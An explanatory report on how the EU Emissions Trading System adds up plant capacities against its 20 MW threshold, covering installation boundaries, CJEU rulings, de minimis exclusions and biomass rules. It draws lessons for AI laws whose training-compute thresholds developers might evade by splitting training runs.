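# Aggregation rules in the EU Emissions Trading System and their use against split AI training

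## Size thresholds and what it means to split an activity

An aggregation rule is a legal rule that adds up the parts of an activity and compares the total with a size threshold. The European Union applies one in its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a market in rights to emit greenhouse gases. A plant that burns fuel falls under the EU ETS only if its total capacity exceeds 20 megawatts (MW). Officials count the plant's boilers, turbines and kilns together, so an owner cannot take the plant out of the system merely by replacing one large boiler with two small ones.

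Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have since introduced their own size thresholds, based on the computation used to train a model. A developer might stay below them by splitting the training into smaller pieces. An aggregation rule is one possible remedy, and European officials have applied one to industrial plants for about two decades.

### How the EU ETS works

The EU ETS started in 2005 with power stations and energy-intensive industries. The EU extended it to aviation in 2012 and to shipping in 2024. It operates in all EU countries and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and emissions from the sectors it covers have fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. Its legal basis is *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), which the EU has amended many times.

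The system works by "cap and trade". The EU caps the total emissions of all covered plants and operators, and lowers the cap every year. The International Carbon Action Partnership's factsheet *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* gives the 2026 cap for power and industrial plants as 1,185 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

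Allowances divide the cap into tradable pieces, each of which gives its holder the right to emit one tonne. Governments auction most of them and give the rest free to companies, mainly in heavy industry. According to the European Commission, a company must report its emissions every year and surrender enough allowances to cover them all. It can buy more if it runs short, and sell or keep any left over. A company that emits more than its allowances cover is fined €100 per excess tonne, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Understanding the European Union's Emissions Trading Systems (EU ETS)*. For comparison, ICAP puts the average auction price in 2025 at about €73.

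A permit is a licence for a particular installation, which for now can mean a plant together with the equipment that belongs to it. The person who operates or controls the installation, called the operator, must hold the permit and, unlike an allowance, cannot trade it. A national body called the competent authority issues the permit and decides what it covers. The system had 8,704 such installations in 2024.

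Whether a plant that burns fuel needs a permit usually depends on the 20 MW threshold, which has not changed since the system began. The Directive refers to combustion units "with a total rated thermal input exceeding 20 MW". Rated thermal input is the maximum rate at which a unit can take in fuel energy, so it is larger than the useful output. A generator that turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity reaches 20 MW of input when it produces only 8 MW of power. Because rated thermal input measures capacity rather than use, a boiler that stands cold for most of the year has the same rating as an identical boiler that never stops.

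### Training compute and the AI thresholds

A developer trains an AI model by running a program that uses a large amount of data to repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is one continuous job of this kind, usually carried out on a cluster, a set of AI chips networked to work on the same job.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers typically use floating-point numbers to represent real numbers. A FLOP count is a total, but the similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, and writers do not always distinguish the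 two.

The total number of operations a cluster performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each carrying out 4×10^14 useful operations a second. The cluster performs 4×10^18 operations a second and reaches a total of 10^25 after about 29 days. A cluster half the size would need 58 days.

The AI Act sets its threshold at that figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act as it stood in July 2026 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It classifies models with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

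California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A developer that exceeds the threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates have a combined yearly revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The full statute is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both laws count some computation beyond the first training run, such as later fine-tuning.

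A recital to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes cumulative compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. It acknowledges that the full range of those capabilities may become clear only once the model is on the market, whereas a developer can estimate compute beforehand. Predictability also matters under California's SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the statute's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

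The two thresholds differ in legal force, which affects how much a developer gains by staying under them. The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk. A model below it may still be classified as having systemic risk if an evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it on other criteria, such as its number of parameters or registered users. SB 53 has no comparable second way for a model to meet its definition of a frontier model, so a developer that keeps its count of operations at or below 10^26 stays outside the law's definition.

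Thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and governments. Splitting is of limited use to a developer far above the threshold. A model that takes 5×10^26 FLOP would need at least 50 parts to keep each from exceeding 10^25, whereas one that takes slightly more than 10^25 needs only two. The incentive to split is therefore greatest just above the threshold, and raising the threshold would shift that incentive to larger models.

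### Threshold splitting

Threshold splitting means dividing one activity into parts so that each part falls below a legal size threshold. For example, a factory that needs 24 MW of fuel input exceeds the EU ETS threshold of 20 MW if it uses a single boiler. It could burn just as much fuel with two 12 MW boilers, neither of which exceeds the threshold on its own.

Natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of fuel energy, so the two boilers would emit about 42,000 tonnes a year if they ran constantly at full load. Allowances for that amount would cost about €3.1 million at the average auction price of 2025. A real factory would run its boilers less hard and might receive some free allowances, but even a fraction of this sum could pay for rearranging some pipework.

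The equivalent in AI is a developer that trains a model with 6×10^24 FLOP, saves the parameters, and then starts a second run of 6×10^24 FLOP from the saved parameters. Neither run exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the finished model took 1.2×10^25 FLOP to train. The AI Act's presumption would not apply to it if each run were counted separately.

The two examples differ in timing, which matters when carrying a rule from one field to the other. An inspector can add up the capacities of two boilers on a single day, before either has burned any fuel, and the total describes what the plant could do from then on. Training compute accumulates over time, so a total for two runs describes work already done. The second run may begin a year after the first, on different machines, and the developer may not have planned it when the first run ended.

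Most division of this kind has practical causes unrelated to the law. A factory may install two boilers so that one can supply steam while engineers service the other, because summer demand is half of winter demand, or because the business grew and the first boiler became too small. An AI training run may likewise stop because hardware fails. A team may want to test a half-trained model before paying for the rest of the training, and it will often train a general model first and adapt it to particular tasks later. A company may spread its chips over several buildings because no single site has enough electricity.

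Deliberate and innocent division can look the same from the outside. The two boilers have the same pipes and fuel supply whether the owner chose them for reliability or to avoid buying allowances, and the owner may well have had both reasons. A rule that applied only to deliberate avoidance would require officials to prove what managers were thinking, and would reward firms that kept no record of it. It could also put two identical plants on different sides of the threshold. The European Union's definition of an installation depends on physical facts, such as whether activities have a technical connection, and contains no test of motive.

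An aggregation rule that ignores motive will also apply to people who never meant to avoid a threshold, so it is tolerable only if it adds together things that belong together. Two bakeries in the same town, with different owners and 12 MW of ovens each, are not a 24 MW plant in any useful sense. Similarly, two training runs of 6×10^24 FLOP do not make a model of 1.2×10^25 FLOP if one produces a speech recogniser and the other trains a chatbot from scratch. Much of the difficulty in writing an aggregation rule is deciding which parts belong to one activity.

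### Why the parts are added together

The Commission's guidance on which installations the EU ETS covers justifies aggregation on the grounds of equal treatment. Plants of equal capacity should face the same obligations, whether they have one large unit or several small ones. This reason is broader than preventing avoidance, because it would hold even if no operator had ever tried to cheat. A factory with one 24 MW boiler competes with a factory that has two 12 MW boilers, and a system that made only the first pay for its emissions would be hard to defend.

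A legislator worried about small units could lower the threshold. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) proposes this for shipping, reducing the minimum size for several types of ship from 5,000 to 400 gross tonnage, partly to treat different categories of ship equally. But a lower threshold also brings in small operators, and larger ones still have an incentive to divide. Two 12 MW boilers are each below the current combustion limit. If the limit were 10 MW, three 8 MW boilers would each be below it and provide the same total capacity. Aggregation covers large operators that split their activity into small units, without bringing in small operators. That suits a statute such as SB 53, whose findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

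The argument from equal treatment applies only partly to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever boiler it comes from, so the emissions of separate units always add up, even when the law has practical reasons not to add them. Capabilities combine less reliably. Two training runs that feed one model can make it more capable than either would alone, and the case for counting them together is then as good as it is for boilers. But if the runs produce two smaller, unrelated models, their total compute describes neither model. An aggregation rule for training therefore needs some account of how the results of one piece of work enter another. The emissions rules contain no ready-made test for this because they cover plants and sites.

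A developer can split training in three main ways. It can split the work across runs, as in the example of the saved parameters. It can split it across companies, so that one firm trains a model to just below the threshold and an affiliate or partner continues from there. Or it can split it across clusters, with chips in several data centres each doing a share of the computation. A threshold on the model's total compute already covers the last arrangement on paper, because the total does not depend on where the chips are. However, an inspector who sees only one of the data centres would find only part of the computation. Developers can also combine these methods. For example, two companies could each carry out several runs on clusters in different countries and contribute all the results to a single model.

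## Deciding what counts as one installation

Someone has to decide which equipment belongs to an installation before an official can add up its capacity and compare the total with the 20 MW threshold. A factory with two 12 MW boilers needs a permit only if both boilers belong to the same installation.

Article 3(e) of Directive 2003/87/EC defines an installation as a "stationary technical unit" where one or more of the activities listed in Annex I to the Directive take place. The installation also includes "any other directly associated activities which have a technical connection with" the activities on that site, if they "could have an effect on emissions and pollution".

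### Site, installation and unit

An official can draw the boundary most easily by starting with the site, which is the whole location, then identifying the installations on it, and then listing the units in each installation. For example, a harbour site might hold a power station and a brickworks that share only a gate. These are two installations, and the power station might contain six units, such as four boilers and two emergency generators.

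The Directive uses "unit" in two senses. The "technical unit" in Article 3(e) is the whole plant, while the "units" in Annex I are the individual boilers, burners and turbines inside it.

"Stationary" excludes vehicles, but it can include equipment that is movable. Many businesses keep backup generators in shipping containers, and the Commission's guidance on which installations the EU ETS covers treats these as stationary. They operate in one place, and if movable equipment were exempt, an owner could reduce the capacity that counts by mounting a boiler on a skid. Under the monitoring rules that applied from 2013, operators left out emissions from mobile machinery used for transport, such as forklifts and locomotives.

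Some entries in Annex I cover a specific industry, such as the production of cement clinker, and set a threshold in tonnes per day. The entry for burning fuel is much wider because the Directive defines combustion as "any oxidation of fuels", however the heat or power is used. It therefore includes a gas-fired dryer in a paper mill as well as a power station's boiler.

The definition is slightly circular. An installation is a place where a listed activity goes on, but burning fuel is a listed activity only in an installation above 20 MW. Under a strict reading, officials would never add together the capacities of two 12 MW boilers, because neither boiler carries out a listed activity by itself. Annex I avoids this result by requiring officials to add up the capacities of all the fuel-burning units in the installation. The sensible way to apply both provisions is to draw a provisional boundary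 around the units that work together, add up their capacities, and only then decide whether a listed activity is present.

### Associated activities and technical connections

Equipment that supports the listed activity without being part of it is harder to classify. It counts as part of the installation if it is directly associated with that activity, is technically connected to it, and could affect emissions.

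Under the Commission's guidance, a practical test for direct association is whether production could continue without the activity. Suppose a paper mill burns gas to make steam and purifies its boiler water in a separate building. The purification is directly associated because the boilers would soon have to stop without it. The mill's staff canteen would fail the test, since the mill could run without it.

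An inspector can usually see a technical connection. The Commission's standard examples are pipes and conveyor belts, and cables sometimes qualify. It makes sense not to count every cable, because almost every building in Europe has one to the public grid, and a whole country would then be one installation. A line that runs only from a backup generator to the factory it serves is much better evidence that the two are part of the same installation.

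The mill's water building also meets the last condition if it uses steam from the boilers, because the amount it uses affects how much gas they burn.

The Commission also tells authorities to draw boundaries as broadly as possible. This favours aggregation in doubtful cases and makes it harder for an owner to have two boiler houses on one site treated as separate installations. The drawback is that operators may have to describe and monitor equipment that contributes very little to their emissions.

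### The coal store across the road

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, first applied these conditions to a disputed boundary in a Dutch case. *Elektriciteits Produktiemaatschappij Zuid-Nederland EPZ NV v Bestuur van de Nederlandse Emissieautoriteit* (2016) concerned a 406 MW coal-fired power station that used an average of 2,500 tonnes of coal a day. Its operator, EPZ, kept the coal for six months to a year at a storage site about 800 metres away, across a public road. A conveyor belt then carried it over the road to the power station, where EPZ milled it to powder and burned it.

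Coal in a heap reacts slowly with the air, heats up and gives off carbon dioxide. EPZ calculated its fuel use as the coal it had bought, minus any coal "exported from the installation", with a correction for changes in stock. If the coal lost in the heap counted as exported, EPZ would not have to account for its emissions. The Dutch emissions authority took the view that it did not count as exported, and in November 2013 refused to approve the change EPZ wanted in its monitoring plan. EPZ went to court, and the Dutch Council of State asked the CJEU whether the coal store was part of the installation.

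The judgment gives no figure for the losses, but they could be significant. A tonne of hard coal produces about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so if self-heating consumed 1% of a year's supply, the heap would emit about 22,000 tonnes.

The power station clearly carried out a listed activity. The store did not. Even if self-heating was a form of combustion, nothing in the file showed that the store's thermal input exceeded 20 MW, so it could belong to the installation only as an associated activity. The CJEU found that it met all three conditions:

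- The power station could not function without coal, and this was enough in itself to make the association direct.
- A technical connection exists where an activity forms part of the same technical process as the combustion. The conveyor belt and the practical organisation of the store established one "in any event".
- The heap gave off greenhouse gases, so it could have an effect on emissions.

The Court held that the store was part of the installation and that the 800 metres and the public road were "of no relevance". It also held that the lost coal was not exported from the installation, because the monitoring regulation uses the word "export" rather than "loss" and aims to cover all emissions from every source.

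The ruling on distance fits the text of the ETS Directive. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, which governs pollution permits, has a very similar definition but requires associated activities to be "on the same site". Article 3(e) of the ETS Directive requires them to have a connection with activities on the site, but not to be there themselves. An owner therefore cannot shrink an installation by moving part of the process to a nearby site. This part of the case would also carry over most easily to AI training, where chips in distant buildings can work on a single job.

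### What makes a site

EPZ did not produce a general definition of a site. The European Commission's *Guidance on allocation for mergers and splits* (2019), which is not legally binding, says in an annex that what counts as a site often has to be decided case by case. Neither a fence nor the operator's ownership of the land is convincing evidence of where a site ends, but a technical connection between two areas may indicate that they belong to one installation "and hence to one site".

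An official may therefore have to trace the pipes and belts to find out how far the site extends, though they would rather identify the site first and then look for installations on it. The advantage is that an owner cannot change the extent of the site by putting up a fence or selling a strip of land.

Common ownership does not by itself make two plants one installation. According to the European Commission, if a company buys two plants that are some distance apart, had different operators and shared no associated activities, they remain separate installations. Plants with specific technical connections, however, can count as one installation even if they are far apart.

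The Commission's treatment of transport is less robust. The Commission assumes that carrying materials by truck, train or ship is not a technical connection. However, a private road, railway or waterway with no link to the public network may itself be part of the installation, particularly if its only purpose is to join the two areas.

If EPZ had replaced its conveyor with trucks on the public road, the coal store would have fallen outside the installation on the Commission's assumption, even though the power station would have needed the same coal from the same heap and the heap would have given off the same gas. The CJEU might have disagreed, since it asks whether an activity forms part of the same technical process, but it did not have to decide the point because EPZ used a conveyor. Switching to trucks would have been expensive for EPZ, as 2,500 tonnes a day is about 100 loads of 25 tonnes,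 but it would cost very little for a factory that moves a few pallets between two buildings.

### Equipment that emits nothing

In *Energieversorgungscenter Dresden-Wilschdorf GmbH & Co. KG v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2021), five years after the coal heap case, the CJEU had to decide about machines that, unlike the heap, did not emit carbon dioxide themselves.

MRF (2021), a Danish case report, reproduces the full judgment, which sets out the facts. The company, EDW, ran gas engines in Germany that produced heat and power for a single customer, a semiconductor factory belonging to Global Foundries. Part of the heat went to absorption chillers, which use heat to produce cold. The chillers supplied the factory with water at 5°C or 11°C and emitted no greenhouse gases. The factory was outside the EU ETS.

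Because the chillers made noise, German pollution law treated them and the gas engines as one installation. The German law on emissions trading took an installation's boundaries from the pollution permit, so the authorities placed the chillers inside EDW's installation.

Nobody disputed that EDW needed an emissions permit, but the installation's boundary affected how many free allowances it received. The German emissions trading authority granted EDW 63,770 allowances, and a further 14,497 after an objection. EDW sued for another 121,013. The administrative court in Berlin asked the CJEU whether a country may include in an installation ancillary units that emit no greenhouse gases.

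The Court ruled against the German approach on noise. The Directive defines emissions as releases of greenhouse gases, so "emissions and pollution" in Article 3(e) can refer only to those gases. The German government objected that the EU had deliberately used almost the same definition of an installation in its pollution laws, so a boundary drawn under one should serve for the other. The Court replied that the pollution laws cover a wider range of harms, including vibration, heat and noise. The Directive does require countries to coordinate the two permits, but this procedural rule cannot change which installations the EU ETS covers, so a pollution permit does not settle the boundary.

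The chillers could still be part of the installation as an associated activity. Under Article 3(e), such an activity's effect on emissions need only be possible, and the activity need not emit anything itself. EDW's engines produced part of their heat for the chillers, so the chillers' demand affected how hard the engines worked and how much they emitted. The Court held that national law may include such units if they meet all the conditions of Article 3(e), and left the Berlin court to check the remaining conditions. One was a technical connection that contributes to the integrity of the overall technical process, wording the Court took from its Granarolo ruling earlier that year.

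The Court also argued from the purpose of the system that including the chillers could encourage an operator to make them more efficient and so reduce the emissions of the main plant. This argument is weaker than the one from the text, because the operator must surrender allowances for the gas it burns whether or not the chillers are included, and so already has a reason to save heat.

After this ruling, the condition about emissions excludes very little, because almost any equipment that draws heat or power from a plant can affect how much fuel the plant burns. The semiconductor factory, for example, was EDW's only customer, so its demand must have affected the engines at least as much as the chillers did. It also received its hot and cold water directly from EDW. Yet the Court assumed that the factory was outside the system. The most likely reason is that a different company ran it, since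 an installation can have only one operator.

### Research and testing

Annex I excludes installations, and parts of installations, used for research, development and testing of new products and processes. A cement company that builds a small kiln to try out a new recipe does not have to count it, even if the kiln is inside a working factory whose other units all count.

The exclusion depends on what the equipment is for. According to the Commission's guidance, it does not cover a commercial plant that occasionally runs a test. Without this limit, an operator could try a new fuel for a week each year and describe the whole boiler as experimental.

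Trying out a new plant is also different from testing a new product. In a preliminary ruling about a Vattenfall plant (C-457/15), the CJEU held that emissions from an installation's trial period count. The monitoring rules require operators to include emissions from abnormal events and mention start-ups, shut-downs and emergencies, but the Court held that this list is not exhaustive.

A similar exclusion in a rule on training compute would need an equally firm limit, because a developer can plausibly describe almost any training run as an experiment.

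### Different answers in different countries

National authorities apply all these tests, and their practices already differed before the EU ETS existed. Some countries issued one pollution permit for a large industrial complex, while others issued a separate permit for each production plant within it. The ETS definition of an installation comes from the EU's earlier law on these permits, Directive 96/61/EC. The European Commission's *Guidance on Interpretation of "Installation" and "Operator"* (2007) quotes that law's definition, which also begins with a "stationary technical unit".

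The difference is clearest at chemical sites, which often consist of many production plants linked by pipes that carry steam and intermediate products. The Commission acknowledges in its guidance on coverage that the same chemical site may be one installation in one member state and several in another. Suppose such a site has three production plants, each with 9 MW of furnaces. If the site counts as one installation, its 27 MW exceeds the threshold, but if each plant counts separately, none of them needs a permit for burning fuel.

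The choice of what counts as one installation matters less for the largest sites, because their individual plants often exceed 20 MW and Annex I lists several kinds of chemical production separately. For these sites, the choice mainly affects the number of permits and the treatment of small units. It affects coverage most at sites made up of several medium-sized plants.

The Commission could have reduced the variation by defining "site" and "operator" further, but it declined to do so in its guidance. The EU's 2025 guidance on reporting industrial emissions, published on EUR-Lex, shows that such definitions can be written. It has separate sections defining a site, a facility, an installation and an installation part.

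The Dresden ruling removes one source of variation between countries, because a country can no longer rely on a pollution permit that joins two pieces of equipment only because of their noise. Authorities must still judge how direct an association is and whether a connection is technical. This discretion helps them deal with unusual plants and with owners who rearrange equipment to stay below the threshold. But it also allows two companies with identical equipment to face different obligations in different countries, even though equal treatment is the Commission's main reason for adding units together.

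## Adding up the capacities of the units

An official draws a provisional boundary around the units that work together, adds up their capacities, and compares the total with 20 MW. The sum leaves out some equipment, and a plant can also enter the EU ETS because of how much it can produce, even if it burns little fuel.

The rules are in clauses 2 to 5 of Annex I to the ETS Directive. The European Union changed their treatment of biomass in 2023, and the new version has applied since 1 January 2026.

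### Production thresholds

Many of the industry-specific activities in Annex I have thresholds in tonnes, and a few have none, so that a plant of any size is in the system. Some examples are:

| Activity | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Burning fuel | more than 20 MW |
| Cement clinker in rotary kilns | more than 500 tonnes a day |
| Ceramics, including bricks and porcelain | more than 75 tonnes a day |
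| Glass | more than 20 tonnes a day |
| Paper or cardboard | more than 20 tonnes a day |
| Iron or steel | more than 2.5 tonnes an hour |
| Coke, ammonia, nitric acid | none |

Clause 2 is an aggregation rule for these activities. If an installation carries out several in the same category, officials add their capacities together. Two glass furnaces that can each melt 12 tonnes a day therefore exceed the threshold of 20 tonnes. Officials do not add capacities from different categories, so a plant that can melt 12 tonnes of glass and 12 tonnes of rock for mineral wool a day exceeds neither category's 20-tonne threshold.

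Under clause 4, if a unit serves an activity that has a production threshold, that threshold takes precedence over the 20 MW threshold. A brickworks that can fire 100 tonnes a day is in the EU ETS even if its kilns and dryers have a thermal input of only 6 MW.

The clause is less clear about a plant in the opposite position, such as a porcelain works that can fire 70 tonnes a day but has 24 MW of kilns. "Precedence" might mean only that officials check the production threshold before the thermal one, so the works would still need a permit for burning fuel. Or it might mean that only the production threshold counts, so the works would be excluded. The Commission's guidance on which installations the EU ETS covers favours including the works. If a plant passes no production threshold, officials go on to add up the thermal inputs of its units, and they do not leave out its kilns merely because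 they serve an activity with a threshold in tonnes.

### Thermal input

Clause 3 contains the aggregation rule for burning fuel and lists the units whose capacities officials may have to add up, including boilers, turbines, furnaces, dryers, engines, fuel cells and flares. A flare burns off unwanted gas and usually produces no useful heat, but it counts because the Directive defines combustion without regard to how the heat is used. An electric boiler does not count because it burns no fuel.

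Units with a rated thermal input under 3 MW do not count either, under a de minimis exclusion (a rule that leaves very small parts out of a sum). The limit applies to fuel input, so a boiler that delivers 2.8 MW of heat at 90% efficiency counts, because it takes in about 3.1 MW.

Clause 5 applies once an installation has exceeded any threshold in Annex I, whether in megawatts or tonnes. The permit must then include every unit that burns fuel, apart from those that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste. Units under 3 MW are therefore included, even though they do not count towards the capacity threshold. In the brickworks, the permit would cover even a small gas boiler that heats the offices.

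### The order of the steps

The Commission's guidance arranges these rules as a decision tree. An official who already knows the boundary of the installation takes the following steps:

1. Check whether sustainable biomass, such as wood that meets the EU's environmental criteria, produced more than 95% of the installation's emissions on average over the preceding five-year period. If so, the installation is outside the EU ETS.
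2. Check whether the installation exceeds the threshold of a specific activity, such as 75 tonnes a day for ceramics. If so, it is in.
3. Otherwise, list all the units that burn fuel, with their rated thermal inputs.
4. Cross out units that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste, and units under 3 MW.
5. Add up the rest.
6. Compare the total with 20 MW. If it is higher, the installation is in, and the official puts the units under 3 MW back on the list for the permit.

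A total of exactly 20 MW is not enough.

The guidance still shows an older step in which officials excluded units that burned only biomass, but the Commission has struck it through to mark it as deleted. The strikethrough often disappears when the text is copied, so someone working from a copy could apply the old step by mistake.

The treatment of waste may also change. Since 2024, operators of municipal waste incinerators above 20 MW have had to monitor and report their emissions but not surrender allowances for them. In July 2026 the Commission proposed a separate entry for waste incineration from 2031, with a threshold of 3 tonnes of non-hazardous waste an hour. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026), clause 5 would then exempt only hazardous waste units from the permit. The proposal would not alter clauses 2 to 4, so the 3 MW exclusion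 would remain.

### Two worked examples

One example in the guidance is an installation with twelve units: three of 4 MW, one of 9 MW and eight of 2 MW.

| Units | Total capacity | Counted in the sum | Covered by the permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 MW | 12 MW | 12 MW | 12 MW |
| 1 × 9 MW | 9 MW | 9 MW | 9 MW |
| 8 × 2 MW | 16 MW | 0 MW | 16 MW |
| Total | 37 MW | 21 MW | 37 MW |

The installation needs a permit because 21 MW is more than 20 MW, and the permit then covers all 37 MW.

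If the operator had bought an 8 MW unit instead of the 9 MW one, the counted total would be exactly 20 MW and the whole plant would be outside the system, despite having 36 MW of equipment. Running constantly on natural gas, the plant would emit about 63,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Allowances for that amount would cost about €4.6 million at the average 2025 auction price. Few plants run that hard, but an operator close to the threshold has a reason to consider the size of each new unit carefully.

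If the permit covered only the units in the sum, the operator could avoid part of the cost by running the 2 MW units as much as possible and the larger ones less. Clause 5 prevents this. It probably also makes monitoring easier. A plant's gas often arrives through one main meter, and under the clause the operator does not have to work out which unit burned it.

The other example is a foundry with 15 MW of units for iron and 15 MW for brass. Annex I has separate entries for processing ferrous metals, such as iron, and non-ferrous metals, such as brass, each with a threshold of 20 MW. The foundry exceeds neither threshold, and its two capacities are not added together under clause 2 because the activities belong to different categories. But the general entry for burning fuel applies to the whole installation, whatever the fuel is for, and under clause 3 the foundry has 30 MW, so it needs a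 permit.

Without the general entry, a company could stay out of the system by making two kinds of product in one plant. An aggregation rule that works only within categories depends heavily on how the legislator defines them.

### Capacity and use

These figures are capacities, so the sum doesn't depend on how much each unit runs. It is also calculated as if all the units, usually including backup units, could run at once.

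Capacity is a rough guide to emissions. A 25 MW gas boiler that runs at full load for 1,000 hours a year emits about 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A 19 MW boiler that runs for 8,000 hours emits about 30,000 tonnes. Only the 25 MW boiler needs a permit, although it emits a sixth as much.

There are good reasons to base the threshold on capacity rather than use. An operator needs to know whether a new plant requires a permit before starting it up, when it has no emissions to measure. Capacity also changes only when someone alters the equipment, whereas a threshold based on use could move a factory in and out of the system as its orders rose and fell. And an inspector can check capacity by reading the plates on the boilers, without trusting the operator's records of past fuel use. Countries can exempt some plants with low emissions, but that decision comes after the capacities are added up.

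### One kiln with many burners

Because units under 3 MW are left out of the sum, the total depends on what counts as a single unit. A large kiln often has several burners along its length, all heating the same chamber. Suppose two kilns each have a thermal input of 12 MW, one from two 6 MW burners and the other from six 2 MW burners. If each burner counted as a unit, the first kiln would add 12 MW to the sum and the second would add nothing, even though both would fire the same bricks with the same amount of fuel.

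The Commission's guidance therefore treats the kiln as the unit. Its capacity is the combined capacity of its burners, which is 12 MW in both cases. Otherwise an owner could take a kiln out of the sum just by replacing its burners.

It makes more sense to treat a burner as a unit only when it is not part of a larger piece of equipment. Counting both a kiln and its burners would count the same fuel twice. The Directive's wording does not make this obvious, because Clause 3 lists "burners" as units alongside kilns and furnaces, and someone reading it literally could count every burner separately.

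The rule is easy to apply to a kiln because the burners share a chamber and none of them would be useful without it. It is harder to apply to boilers, because manufacturers can mount several small ones on one frame, with shared pipes and controls, and sell them as a single product. If each boiler has its own combustion chamber and can run alone, the operator has a good argument that each is a separate unit. An authority could answer that the product works as one boiler. It should at least insist that operators describe such equipment the same way for every purpose.

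### Biomass since 2026

Under the old rules, installations that used only biomass were outside the EU ETS. Officials also left out biomass units when they added up the capacity of other installations. A unit could burn fossil fuel when starting up or shutting down and still count as a biomass unit.

Neither rule still applies. Biomass units of 3 MW or more now count like any others, and the exemption for whole installations depends on the 95% criterion. The change can bring a plant into the ETS or take it out.

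Under the old rules, a factory with a 15 MW gas boiler and a 10 MW wood boiler was outside the EU ETS because only the gas boiler counted. Both boilers now count, so the factory has a capacity of 25 MW and is included, unless it burns so little gas that it meets the 95% criterion. Sustainable biomass has an emission factor of zero in the EU ETS, which means that operators do not have to surrender allowances for the carbon dioxide it releases, so the factory's operator will pay mostly for emissions from the gas.

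A heating plant might have a 40 MW wood boiler and a 22 MW gas boiler for cold weather. It used to be in the system because the gas boiler alone exceeded the threshold. Suppose it burns 200,000 megawatt-hours of wood and 15,000 of gas in an average year. Wood releases about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas about 0.2, so the plant emits 80,000 tonnes from wood and 3,000 from gas. Biomass accounts for 96% of the total, so the plant is now outside the system.

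This calculation has to use the carbon dioxide that the wood physically releases, because with an emission factor of zero, the biomass share would always be zero and no plant could meet the criterion. Wood releases about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same energy, so a plant can get up to about 9.5% of its fuel energy from gas and still have a biomass share of emissions above 95%.

Spain and Sweden each proposed listing one installation as covered by the system, although biomass had produced more than 95% of its emissions. A 2026 decision published on EUR-Lex applies the criterion and requires their exclusion.

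The 95% criterion is the only step in the decision tree that depends on what a plant did in the past. It requires five years of fuel records and evidence that the biomass was sustainable, so it takes more work to check than a boiler's capacity. But it means officials no longer have to find out which fuel each boiler uses before adding up the capacities of the rest.

### What the 3 MW exclusion leaves open

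The exclusion applies to each small unit separately, and Annex I sets no limit on how many an installation can have. Ten 2.9 MW boilers have a combined capacity of 29 MW, but they count as zero toward the threshold.

An owner does not need to replace the whole plant with small units. The table compares several ways of providing 24 MW, along with the ten boilers, for a plant that exceeds no other threshold in Annex I.

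| Boilers | Total capacity | Counted in the sum | Permit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 24 MW | 24 MW | 24 MW | Yes |
| 2 × 12 MW | 24 MW | 24 MW | Yes |
| 8 × 3 MW | 24 MW | 24 MW | Yes |
| 1 × 20 MW and 2 × 2 MW | 24 MW | 20 MW | No |
| 10 × 2.9 MW | 29 MW | 0 MW | No |

The fourth row is the most worrying, because the factory stays out of the system with one boiler of 20 MW and two of 2 MW. An owner who wants a total capacity of *T* megawatts, where *T* is more than 20, can stay out by putting only *T* − 20 megawatts into units under 3 MW. The number of small units needed is the smallest whole number greater than (*T* − 20) / 3, which is two for a 24 MW plant, four for a 29 MW plant and eleven for a 50 MW plant.

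The Commission justifies the exclusion in its guidance by the administrative burden of including many small sources. This is reasonable for the sites the Commission seems to have in mind, such as a hospital or university, which may have dozens of small boilers and heaters installed in different buildings over many years. Without the exclusion, such a site would have to list them all to find out whether they added up to more than 20 MW, and might then have to monitor every one. But a factory that already needs a permit because of its large boilers has to monitor its fuel anyway, so including the small units adds much less work.

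Small units also have disadvantages, which limit how much owners will exploit the gap. Ten boilers need ten burners and more maintenance than one, and some processes need a single large furnace. But these disadvantages are minor for an owner who has to move only 4 MW of capacity into small units, and nothing in clause 3 allows an authority to count those units even if the owner chose them to avoid the threshold.

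A limit on the combined capacity of the excluded units would close most of the gap. For example, the rule could ignore units under 3 MW only if their combined capacity was no more than 5 MW. The ten boilers would then count as 29 MW. The factory with one 20 MW boiler and two of 2 MW would still stay outside the system, but no plant above 25 MW could. However, the hospital would again have to list its boilers, at least until it was clear whether they exceeded the limit. The same choice would arise with a rule on training compute that ignored small runs, but a limit on their total should be easier to apply because a computer can log every run automatically.

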